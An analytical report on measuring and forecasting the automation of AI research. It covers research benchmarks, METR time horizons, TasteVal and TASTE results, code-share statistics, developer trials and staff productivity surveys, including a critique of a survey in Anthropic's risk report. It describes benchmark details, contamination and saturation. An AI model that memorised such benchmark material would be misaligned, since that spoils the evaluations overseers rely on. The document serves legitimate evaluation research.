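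The standard for promptness ought to be stricter than it was in 1967. Under the old plan, a monthly series scored zero if it appeared later than the 20th of the second month after the one it covered, so most company reports on AI research would already score zero. Delay also causes larger errors when things are speeding up. If labour uplift were doubling every six months, a figure three months old would be about 30% too low.

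Nobody can score timing and conformity in the same way. Conformity requires alternating expansions and contractions, and AI progress has so far had no contractions. For timing, the difficulty is the number of events. Moore found that a typical well-behaved series led at about 43% of turns, so he took 43% as the chance of a lead at any one turn. In the 1967 plan the points for consistency, out of 60, are

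240 × (0.25 − *P*),

where *P* is the probability of getting at least as many leads by chance, and a negative result counts as zero. An indicator that correctly led one acceleration would have a *P* of 0.43 and score nothing. After two successes out of two it would score 16, and after three out of three, 41. So even if a signal had moved well ahead of whatever happened at Anthropic in 2026, Moore and Shiskin would have given it no credit for consistency.

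Simply dropping these two criteria would be a mistake. On the other four alone, durable-goods orders would score 72, and so would Moore and Shiskin's random numbers if someone had collected them just as carefully and believed that they measured something important. On all six, orders would score 78 and the random series about 43. Comparison with the historical record showed that the random series was worthless, so a scoring system without that record needs another way to detect such series.

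### What can stand in for a record

One substitute is a causal account of what has to happen first, like the argument that orders precede output. Such an account can establish the sequence of events but gives little information about the time between them. The argument about orders was sound, yet the lead times still varied enormously, so a causal account of AI research would not justify promising, say, nine months' notice.

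Evidence can also come from related kinds of work that AI has already taken over. Economists have long judged new data series by older, related ones. When Moore put durable-goods orders on his list in 1950, the official series went back only to 1939, and he relied partly on older records of orders for goods such as pine lumber, oak flooring and structural steel. Software engineering could serve the same purpose for AI research. An analyst might use the month when AI first wrote more than half of a company's new code as the reference event. At Anthropic, this must have happened between early 2025 and May 2026. The analyst could then check whether test scores, use by staff and hiring changed before that month, and how long before, and repeat the check for other companies.

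The comparison could still mislead. Companies adopted similar coding models at about the same time, so five companies would not provide as much evidence as five separate recessions. Computers can also check code more easily than they can check a choice of research direction, which may have made companies unusually quick to use coding models once the models were able to do the work. Moore and Shiskin give an example of how far related series can differ. The unemployment rate for married men appeared to turn 15 months before business peaks, but this was based on only two peaks. The rate for all workers, which had a much longer history, suggested that the true lead was closer to four months. Both series showed unemployment turning before business peaks, so the second was useful mainly for correcting the estimated lead.

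Choosing the signals before the event would also help. Mitchell and Burns advised analysts to test themselves on the figures available six, four and two months before past recoveries, but to distrust a high score because it is hard to forget what happened next. Moore's check on the 1938 list was most convincing for the recovery, because Mitchell and Burns had published the list in May 1938, a month before the recovery began. Anyone proposing AI indicators now could likewise publish the list, the definitions and the expected order of movement in advance.

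### A proposed order of signals

The automation of AI research would plausibly show up first in what models can do, then in how much researchers use them, then in how people and compute are allocated, and finally in faster progress. A model has to be able to do a task before researchers can usefully give it that task. Researchers have to use the model for a while before managers know which people they can move to other work, or how much more compute the extra experiments need. No one can measure a faster pace until those experiments produce improvements that go into a new model.

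*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics that fit these steps. It treats tests of ability as leading indicators of whether AI could automate research. To track actual automation, it suggests staff surveys, records of how researchers spend their time, and the use of AI in high-stakes decisions. Its organisational measures include the number of researchers, the distribution of compute, and the capital share, which is compute spending as a percentage of all spending on AI research. It recommends reading the metrics together because each has weaknesses that others can offset.

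Any step in the sequence could fail to lead to the next. Chan and colleagues note that difficulties in fitting AI into real work may keep high test scores from raising productivity. Later in the sequence, a shortage of compute could keep progress on trend even after researchers hand over most of their work to AI.

Some steps may also happen out of order. A company that expects automation might buy chips or stop hiring a year before its models are good enough, and competition or cheap capital could lead it to buy chips even if it didn't expect automation. The capital share could therefore rise before the company uses AI to automate research, or for unrelated reasons. Headcount could also change last, if a company kept its researchers after AI had taken over much of their work. How researchers spend their time is probably a better early sign of reallocation than how many there are, because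 their tasks can change without a change in their contracts.

The sequence also loops, because faster progress produces more able models. If a company doubled its compute and got better models as a result, ability and use would both rise after the acceleration had begun, and an analyst who started watching then would mistake an effect of the acceleration for a warning of it. If each step took only weeks, the lead times would be too short to be useful. Outsiders might also see the steps in the wrong order, because a company can use a model internally for months before it publishes the test scores.

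## Research benchmarks and time horizons

If automation shows up first in what models can do, benchmarks of research ability should give the earliest warning. For that, their scores would have to start rising well before laboratories hand research over to models, and keep rising until they do. On many benchmarks, though, models reach the top of the scale while people are still doing much of the research.

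### The first research benchmarks

OpenAI published MLE-bench in October 2024 and PaperBench in April 2025. METR published RE-Bench in November 2024.

| Benchmark | Task | Scoring | Human comparison | First results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | 75 past machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle | Whether the entry would have won a medal | The original competitors | The best agent won at least a bronze medal in 17% of competitions |
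| RE-Bench | Seven open-ended engineering problems, such as making a GPU program run faster | 0 for the starting code, 1 for a strong reference solution, with no upper limit | 61 experts, who made 71 eight-hour attempts | Agents scored four times as high as people when both had two hours, and half as high when both had 32 |
| PaperBench | Reproducing 20 machine-learning papers without the authors' code | A model grades 8,316 small items, using rubrics written with the papers' authors | Researchers with PhD training, on three of the papers | The best agent scored 21%. On the three papers, people reached 41% in 48 hours and the best agent tested 27% |

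Whether AI agents or people scored higher on RE-Bench depended on the time allowed. Agents made quick gains and then stalled, while people started slowly but kept finding improvements. In 2024 the agents' stalling looked like an important limit, since most research projects take far longer than eight hours.

RE-Bench no longer separates the best models from people. METR included RE-Bench's problems in a larger suite of tasks, and when it revised that suite in January, it found relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do (METR, 2026). By November, public models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation tasks, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

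Contamination is a bigger problem for MLE-bench and PaperBench, because a model's training data may contain the answers. MLE-bench uses Kaggle competitions, whose winners often publish their methods, and the papers in PaperBench date from 2024. The training data for a 2026 model probably includes a good deal about both, so even a near-perfect score today would be weak evidence that the model could do new research.

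A more basic limitation is that these benchmarks score judgement and programming together, as *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) points out about MLE-bench and RE-Bench. An agent with good ideas and buggy code can get the same low score as one with bad ideas and clean code. Anyone tracking automation needs to tell these two cases apart, because AI has already taken over most of the coding but much less of the judgement.

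### How METR measures a time horizon

Percentage scores from different benchmarks aren't comparable, and none can go above 100. METR avoids both problems by measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans. A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR first hires people to do the tasks, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they are professionals with about five years' experience on average, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of the task. Each model then gets six attempts at every task. Finally METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. It can be written as

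chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the time a skilled person needs, *h* is the model's time horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. Suppose a model has a horizon of eight hours and *b* is 1. It would then succeed at 80% of two-hour tasks, half of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. METR also reports an 80% time horizon, which for this model would be two hours.

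An eight-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The people METR times have never seen the code before, so an eight-hour task is closer to a day's work for a new hire or freelancer than for an experienced employee. A model is also more consistent on any one task than the success curve suggests. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

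METR introduced the method in March 2025, when the best public model had a horizon of about an hour. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months. On a new set of longer, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, more than three working days.

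### From 27 hours to a month

A natural next milestone is a month of full-time work, about 167 hours. The number of doublings needed is

log₂(167 / 27) ≈ 2.6.

This would take about 9 months if horizons double every 3.6 months, and about 18 at the old pace of seven months per doubling. The slower pace may return. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, attributed the speed-up to companies' rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful answers. It argued that companies could not keep expanding this training so quickly once it took up a large part of their computing budgets, and predicted that horizons would return to doubling every seven months in 2026 or 2027. November's estimate does not yet show this slowdown.

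The starting point of 27 hours is less certain than the pace. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if the human times had a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person's time and another's. An error of up to that size in the November figure would mean that the true horizon is between 12 and 62 hours, and that the month-long milestone is 5 to 14 months away at the faster pace.

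Reaching that milestone would also not mean that research had been automated. The experts in METR's 2025 survey thought a threefold acceleration unlikely before 2029 even if AI were beating human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects. A 167-hour time horizon is easier to reach, since a model would only have to succeed half the time on tasks with checkable answers. Acceleration could also come before the milestone. If the pace of progress at Anthropic has already roughly doubled, as METR's estimates allow, it did so while the best public models had time horizons well short of a month, and an indicator set to trigger at 167 hours would have missed it.

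### Choosing experiments

Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal is designed to measure two parts of what researchers call taste, their judgement about which experiments to run and what to conclude. It does not cover the third part, judgement about which problems to work on. The model under test receives a research problem and describes the experiments to run, and a separate coding agent (always Claude Opus 4.8) writes the code, runs it on a single GPU and reports the results. The model can use 40 hours of GPU time over five days. The eight problems cover topics such as choosing training data and defending a model against hostile prompts.

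The 24 human experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They used the same coding agent under the same limits, but had no AI help with designing or interpreting experiments. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the baseline. The score is a compute multiplier. If the baseline needed 20 GPU-hours to reach a result that the model reached in 10, the model's multiplier is 2.

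GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model in the October 2026 results, had 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, and the experts' runs cost $9,123. The multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that. Models have also become less likely to stall as they did on RE-Bench. Only 21% of GPT-5's runs were still improving after 30 GPU-hours, compared with 43% for the more recent Claude Fable 5.1.

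However, improvement in the quality of the models' final results has not accelerated. Relative to the experts' results, quality has doubled about every 15 months since 2023. Both trends come from the same runs, but they can differ because gains become harder to find as a project goes on. If an expert spends the last 20 hours of a 40-hour project on a small improvement, a model that reaches the same result in 20 hours is twice as efficient, even though its result is no better.

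The multiplier is probably the more relevant figure for acceleration, because laboratories are short of compute for experiments. In the earlier calculation, overall progress doubled only when algorithms improved three times as fast, which required a labour uplift of 9 with equal weights on labour and compute. Making experiments 2.3 times as efficient would cut the required uplift to about 4, since the square root of 4 × 2.3 is about 3. This assumes that the gain carries over from one GPU to a laboratory's own experiments, which are much larger and run in parallel. The final results are a better guide to whether models can get further than people do, but an analyst who tracked only those results would have noticed nothing unusual in 2026.

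Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model check 540 of the AI submissions for originality. Most used or combined published methods, some changed a published component, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so a week on a small problem may be too short to show whether models can invent things. The experts had a clear advantage in checking whether improvements were real. The strongest of them first measured how much results varied from run to run, then ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

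### Judging proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell good research proposals from bad ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers independently scored each group of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

Researchers often disagree about proposals. Before discussion, their preferences matched other researchers' 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal. Discussing the proposals and keeping only strongly confident preferences raised agreement to 68%. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. Agreement on the remaining 92 pairs was about 77%.

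The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time overall and 69% of the time when the two proposals addressed different questions. Almost all the models scored close enough to 50% overall that they might have been guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best at practical tasks. The margin of error for each model was about ten percentage points either way, so a real rise from 60% to 70% could easily go unnoticed. Halving the margin would take about four times as many pairs of proposals.

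The best models outperform experts on TasteVal but do much worse than them on TASTE. One explanation is that in TasteVal a model can try an idea, see the score and try again, whereas in TASTE it has to judge a proposal without seeing any results. TasteVal also measures success by what happened when someone ran the experiments, while TASTE measures it by agreement with researchers. A model with better judgement than the researchers would therefore lose marks on TASTE whenever it disagreed with them.

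Other tests find different weaknesses. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that in political economy the newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the researchers' broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches. This test also rewards resemblance to human work, so a good idea that nobody else had would score poorly.

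For early warning, it helps to have one test that models have passed and another that they haven't. TasteVal suggests that models could already be automating experiment design, and a clear rise in scores on a test like TASTE would suggest that the choice of projects might follow. But that rise could come very late, as Toner and colleagues warned.

### When the hard tasks run out

A benchmark is saturated when the best models can do nearly everything in it. Its scores then stop rising even if models keep improving, and they become unreliable well before that. In May 2026 METR added a notice that its measurements of time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Going from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes 3.4 doublings, or about a year at the current pace, so those tasks would have stopped giving reliable measurements about a year before models reached a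 month.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows that time horizon estimates can be confusing as models approach the ceiling. In January, Cotra forecast that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, more than double the figure for the previous model, which had been released two and a half months earlier. Cotra concluded that her forecast was much too low. But the 95% confidence interval for METR's estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, the top of that range is 13 months of progress beyond the bottom, more than the nine months of notice calculated above. The 27-hour estimate from November, measured on different and harder tasks, is close to her original forecast.

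Adding difficult tasks makes time-horizon estimates much more precise. In January METR raised the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31, and the upper limit of Claude Opus 4.5's confidence interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks and had to estimate the rest. Long tasks are expensive to time. At the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn allow for expert labour, three successful attempts at one 167-hour task would cost about $60,000, and a suite of fifty such tasks about $3 million. That is a lot for a small evaluator, though little for the AI industry, and finding dozens of experts with a month to spare may be harder than finding the money.

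Changing the tasks can also change the trend. For models since 2023, METR's old suite gave a doubling time of 165 days and its revised one gave 131. Someone comparing an old result with a new one might mistake the difference for an acceleration. To address this, METR tested 14 models on both suites, much as economists calculate the old and new versions of an index side by side before switching.

TasteVal avoids some of the expense by using open-ended scores. On most of its problems, the only ceiling is a theoretical limit of the data, far beyond what the experts achieved, so a model can pass the experts and keep improving. Jaffe and Sherburn compare the newest models with a strong recent model instead of the human baseline, so they don't need better experts each time. They also keep the problems secret to prevent contamination, but then nobody outside can check whether the problems resemble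 frontier research, and a government would have to take that partly on trust.

### Clean tasks and real research

Benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. They have clear instructions and results that a computer can check, and they don't require negotiating with colleagues. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people assess the whole result instead of running automatic tests. In March 2026, METR reported in its *Notes* that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark.

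METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers thought none of these evaluations were clearly useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving on hard-to-score tasks.

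A benchmark that overstates models' abilities by a constant factor can still be a good leading indicator. TasteVal offers a small test of whether the factor is constant. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule for four of its problems, so models had to work out what counted as progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. These drops are proportionally similar, as one would expect if messiness lowered the multipliers without changing their trend. With only four problems, though, chance could explain either drop.

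Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is enormous and growing. He estimated models' horizons at 80% success from their scores on a capabilities index, then compared them with data from OpenAI and Google on real work inside the companies. For the same models, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may come from requests that no one could have fulfilled, an objection Naam addresses. If 15% of requests were impossible, a model would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On the simple curve used earlier, this would cut its measured horizon by a factor of four, which is a large effect but far smaller than the 33-fold gap.

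If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, it would lengthen the warning by about 18 months, since that is how long five doublings take at the current pace. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October. If that continues, the benchmark's lead over real work will keep growing, and a warning that the event will happen within two years could easily be a false alarm. The best remedy would be to test messy versions of the same tasks alongside the clean ones and have human experts do both. An analyst could then measure the gap and see whether it was changing.

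### Models that outsiders cannot test

The 27-hour figure is for public models, and companies often use a new model internally before releasing it. If a laboratory uses its best model for three months before release, then at the current pace, the newer model it has by the release date would have a horizon of about 48 hours when outsiders are measuring 27. Testing adds more delay, because METR needs at least one or two weeks for each model, and it doesn't test every one. At one point in 2026, its list of models without a time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. If internal use and testing together take four months, nine months of notice falls to about five.

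Contamination and tidy tasks tend to make a warning come too early, but secrecy makes it come too late. Better tasks can't correct that delay, so someone has to test each model when a company starts using it. When METR reviewed internal evidence at Anthropic, it could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, despite redactions that Anthropic said were meant to protect information useful to competitors. The time horizon of Anthropic's best internal model, published as a single number, would probably help competitors much less than the redacted evidence.

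## Staff numbers, staff time and reported productivity

An AI company's staff use its newest models months before outsiders can test them. Changes in how many researchers the company employs, how they spend their time and how much they think AI helps them could therefore reveal automation sooner than public benchmarks do. Companies can collect this evidence easily, but changes in it are often hard to interpret.

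### Headcount and hiring

Automation could lead a company to employ fewer researchers or more. If AI does the work of junior engineers, the company can do the same amount of research with fewer people, which economists call substitution. But if AI lets each researcher get three times as much done for the same salary, research becomes cheaper, and a company with plenty of ideas to test may want so much more of it that it hires more researchers.

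The outcome depends on how strongly the company's demand for research responds to its cost. If labour uplift is *U*, the labour cost of a given piece of research falls to 1/*U*. Let *ε* be the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which the company increases its research when the cost falls by 1%. Headcount then changes by a factor of

*U*^(*ε* − 1).

A fourfold uplift doubles headcount if *ε* is 1.5 and halves it if *ε* is 0.5. A company with spare chips would probably expand its staff, but in one short of chips, extra researchers would mostly wait longer to run their experiments.

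Headcount could also rise as automation advances. Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, because the rest of the work depends on tasks that only people can do, such as setting the research direction. Headcount might then fall only when AI can do those tasks too, so it is best treated as a lagging indicator.

There is too little public data on the leading laboratories to test this. Personnel departments have exact counts, and outsiders can estimate them from LinkedIn, but Chan and colleagues say the figures still need to be compiled and presented. According to Lorica, METR reviewed staffing data in its autumn assessment of Anthropic, so at least one company can supply it. Cunningham and colleagues use rough figures in which research staff triple every year. If that growth held through 2025 and 2026, an analyst waiting for job cuts would have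 seen no sign of automation while AI took over most of the laboratories' coding. The hiring would not have been evidence of automation either, since companies with fast-growing budgets would probably have hired many people anyway.

A breakdown of staff numbers would be more useful than a total, because the total might not change if a company stopped hiring junior engineers but took on more senior scientists. Chan and colleagues suggest counting researchers by team and seniority, and leaving out people who build products or work in sales. Job openings would probably change before the total did, but after the work itself had changed.

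### Researchers' time and AI-written code

Chan and colleagues propose using software to record how researchers spend their time, with an AI system sorting what is on the screen into categories. They would count it as strong evidence of automation if researchers moved from doing research tasks to instructing AI systems and checking the results. The categories have to be chosen carefully, because a single category for coding would show no change if someone who used to spend half the week writing code now spent that time telling agents what to write. The software would also miss thinking done away from the screen, and it can't measure how tiring it is to review an agent's work all day.

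Anthropic has published a 2025 survey in which its staff said they used Claude in 60% of their work. This is a crude measure of time saved, because a task can involve Claude and still take as long as before.

AI's share of new code is easier to count. At Google it was 25% in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Each increase tripled the amount of AI-written code per human-written line, from a third of a line to one line and then to three. If Google's developers kept writing the same amount themselves, the total doubled between autumn 2025 and the 2026 figure. If the total stayed the same, they wrote half as much themselves. The share alone doesn't show whether a company is producing more software or its developers are writing less of it. It also can't go above 100%, so it will soon stop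 being informative.

Another difficulty is that two companies could easily report different shares of AI-written code just because they count different things. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of Anthropic's merged code while output per person rose eightfold, the other 20% would be 1.6 times as much code as each person used to merge in total. Staff are unlikely to be writing more code by hand than before, so Claude's true share is probably higher. Anthropic describes 80% as conservative, because its records miss some of Claude's code and the remainder includes lines that other software generated. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code.

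Code per person has no upper limit, and Kwa (2026) shows how to estimate labour uplift from it. If researchers spent a share *β* of their time coding before AI, and now produce *M* times as much code, then in the simplest model

labour uplift = *M*^*β*.

If *M* is 8 and *β* is one half, the uplift is about 2.8. This assumes that AI helps only with code.

The estimated uplift hardly changes with how easily coding can substitute for other research work. If extra code is of little use without more thinking and experiments, researchers would spend less of their time coding, so AI must have made them about 23 times faster at it for them to produce eight times as much code. Coding would take up 17% of their time, and the uplift would be 2.75. If code could readily replace other work, they would spend 83% of their time coding, they would need to be only five times faster to produce the same amount,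 and the uplift would be 2.9. Records of staff time would show which case is closer to the truth.

The quality of the code matters more. Kwa notes that in METR's early trial of AI tools, developers who could use AI wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines. If the factor at Anthropic is 1.8, real code output there has risen about 4.4-fold. After allowing for AI helping most with the least important code, Kwa gets an uplift of only 1.8 to 2.1. People also write code they would never have bothered with before. For example, Kwa's colleagues at METR have redone a project's entire statistical analysis for one check. Kwa's overall estimate is about 2.5, which on the equal weights used earlier would make AI progress only about 30% faster.

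Changes in who counts as a contributor could distort the figures too. Anthropic divides the amount of code by the number of people who contributed any in the past twelve months. If sales staff started using Claude to write small programs, the average could fall even though every engineer was producing more.

At Anthropic, code per person and AI's share of code appear to be coincident indicators, because they moved at about the same time as the pace of progress. Kwa reports that code per person was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, and 5.8 and then 8 times the old level in the next two quarters. METR's baseline for the company ends in October 2025, so AI's share of code probably passed half around when progress began to speed up. According to Lorica, METR thinks that other factors played a larger part in the acceleration in late 2025.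 Time records would probably be coincident too, or lead by the few months it takes for better experiments to produce a better model.

Another possible leading indicator is Anthropic's measure of how often Claude completes tasks for staff without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, this rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. Staff have reason to delegate more once a model becomes reliable, so the rate should rise before their working time changes much. It also comes from real work, so it avoids the problem of tidy benchmark tasks. However, a Claude model judges whether each task succeeded, and staff may attempt harder tasks as models improve, which would hide some of the improvement.

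### METR's developer trials

None of these measures shows how long the same work would have taken without AI. METR tried to measure this directly in a randomised trial from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers recorded how long each task took and earned $150 an hour.

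Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), according to a later update from METR (2026), but the developers believed AI had cut their time by about 20%. The slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025 and to people who already knew their code very well. The developers' misjudgment remains more relevant, because it gives a reason to doubt any survey in which people estimate their own gains.

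METR began a second trial in August 2025, in which 57 developers did more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the new developers took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included a small slowdown. METR concluded that the true gains were probably larger, because the tasks and people most likely to benefit from AI were missing from the data.

More developers than before refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part told METR they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without. If tasks like that made up a tenth of the new developers' work, measured by the time needed without AI, their true time saving would be about 13% instead of 4%. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably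 made the selection bias worse. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it difficult to say how long any one task had taken.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) puts the overall speed-up in the raw data at about 6%. Adjusting for the missing tasks and developers, with assumptions chosen to favour AI, raises it to about 20%. Even the adjusted figure is far below what staff at AI companies report, although most of these developers were not doing AI research and the trial began before the strongest models of 2026 came out.

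In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR says that recent models speed developers up but that this kind of trial has become unreliable. It is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, and trials in which everyone does the same fixed tasks. Randomly assigning each person to use AI for all tasks or none would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join. Trials also become more expensive as AI improves, because people still have to do tasks the slower way, without AI.

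The refusals might make a useful indicator. If METR repeated the offer every six months at the same pay, the share of developers who refused would show how much they had come to depend on AI. Refusing would mean giving up money, and developers would not have to guess how long the work would have taken. This would be a coincident indicator of automation in coding, but it would provide little information about the rest of research.

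### What staff report

Surveys are the easiest way to learn about work that outsiders can't observe, but small differences in a question can produce very different answers. METR (2026) surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics and managers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times faster with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. A researcher can now build an interactive display of data in a tenth of the time, but if it wasn't worth building before, the gain in value is small. The question about value comes closer to measuring labour uplift.

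Anthropic's own surveys seem to show uplift rising very quickly. The February 2026 figure below comes from the system card Anthropic released with Claude Opus 4.6.

| Survey | Respondents | Estimate requested | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 132 staff | Productivity gain from Claude | 1.5 times |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 16 staff | Productivity gain from Opus 4.6 | 2 times |
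| Anthropic, March 2026 | 130 research staff | Output with Mythos Preview compared with no AI, on projects they would have done anyway | 4 times |
| METR, February–April 2026 | 349 technical workers | Value of work with AI compared with none | 1.4 to 2 times |

The sample, the question and the model changed each time, so we can't tell how much of the rise was real. If individual answers typically differ by a factor of two, sampling error alone makes a median of 2 from 16 people consistent with a true median of about 1.3 to 3.1. For a median of 4 from 130 people, the range is about 3.4 to 4.6.

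It is also unclear what a fourfold gain means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026) gives one reading, a labour uplift of four in the strict sense. Some respondents may instead have estimated how long their current tasks would take without AI, including tasks they would never have attempted without it. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower than four.

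METR's 2025 trial suggests that the figure needs correcting but doesn't establish by how much. The developers thought they were 1.25 times as fast with AI but were really 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing a fourfold uplift by that factor gives 2.7, close to Kwa's estimate from code. Measured in minutes, the same error was an underestimate of about 40 minutes for every 100 minutes the work would have taken without AI. A fourfold uplift means doing 100 minutes of work in 25, and adding 40 gives 65 minutes, or an uplift of only about 1.5. If 40 minutes are always added, the corrected uplift can't exceed 2.5, whatever people report, so a survey corrected this way couldn't detect larger gains.

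A staff estimate of twelvefold would be just as hard to interpret. Dividing it by 1.5 gives about 8. With equal weights on labour and compute, an uplift of 8 would make overall progress about 1.9 times as fast, and an uplift of 12 about 2.2 times. Either would fit METR's central estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. But Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 for that estimate, which would fit any uplift from 1.4 to 23. Staff also know how quickly their company's models are improving and may adjust their answers to match, so agreement between their estimate and METR's would not be strong confirmation. A twelvefold estimate would be better evidence that uplift had risen since March than of how large it was.

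### The survey in the February risk report

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that Opus 4.6 could not automate research. It relied mainly on the survey of 16 staff, because the model had reached the top of most of the company's tests. The most important survey question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several problems with the survey.

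The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Fifteen people who each thought there was a 45% chance would have given the same answer as fifteen who thought it was impossible. The survey's title referred to ASL-4, Anthropic's name for a stricter level of safeguards, and respondents read in the introduction that their answers would help decide whether the model had reached that level. The question appeared in a table labelled as covering capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this framing could encourage answers that made the model look less capable.

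Five of the sixteen initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had misunderstood the threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. But following up only the worrying answers can move the result only towards "unlikely". Some of the other eleven might also have changed their answers if Anthropic had asked them to reconsider.

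Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. According to METR, one of the five had never answered the question directly, even after the follow-up, and Anthropic had wrongly counted the missing response as a negative one. The correct result was fifteen negative answers and one missing. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use.

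A question about the next three months could be a leading indicator, whereas a question about current productivity is at best a coincident one. A warning system should preserve early disagreement such as the five initial answers. Anthropic could have published the original answers next to the revised ones, so that readers could see how many people changed their minds and why.

### Making surveys comparable over time

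A survey meant to give warning should keep the same core question in every round. METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers or people who study productivity, who may judge researchers more accurately than researchers judge themselves. If a company wants to improve the wording, it can give the old version to a random half of the staff and the new version to the rest, then use the difference between their answers to join the old and new results into one series.

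Respondents should give a number instead of choosing from bands. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked how much of someone's work had involved AI twelve months earlier, with options of 0–20%, 20–40% and so on. Bands like these would hide a change from 21% to 39%, or any increase above 80%. Asking people to remember the previous year is also risky. METR's survey respondents recalled an uplift of about 1.3 for March 2025, when experienced developers in its trial were slower with AI, though the two groups were mostly different people doing different work. A company can avoid relying on memory by asking about the present every quarter.

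Surveying many of the same people each time would help separate changes in their views from changes in who works at the company, which matters when it is hiring quickly. New employees should also join the panel, or it will gradually stop representing the company. METR also plans to compare people's forecasts with what they report a year later. Its respondents expected an uplift of 2.5 by March 2027. Such forecasts could serve as a leading indicator if they prove reasonably accurate.

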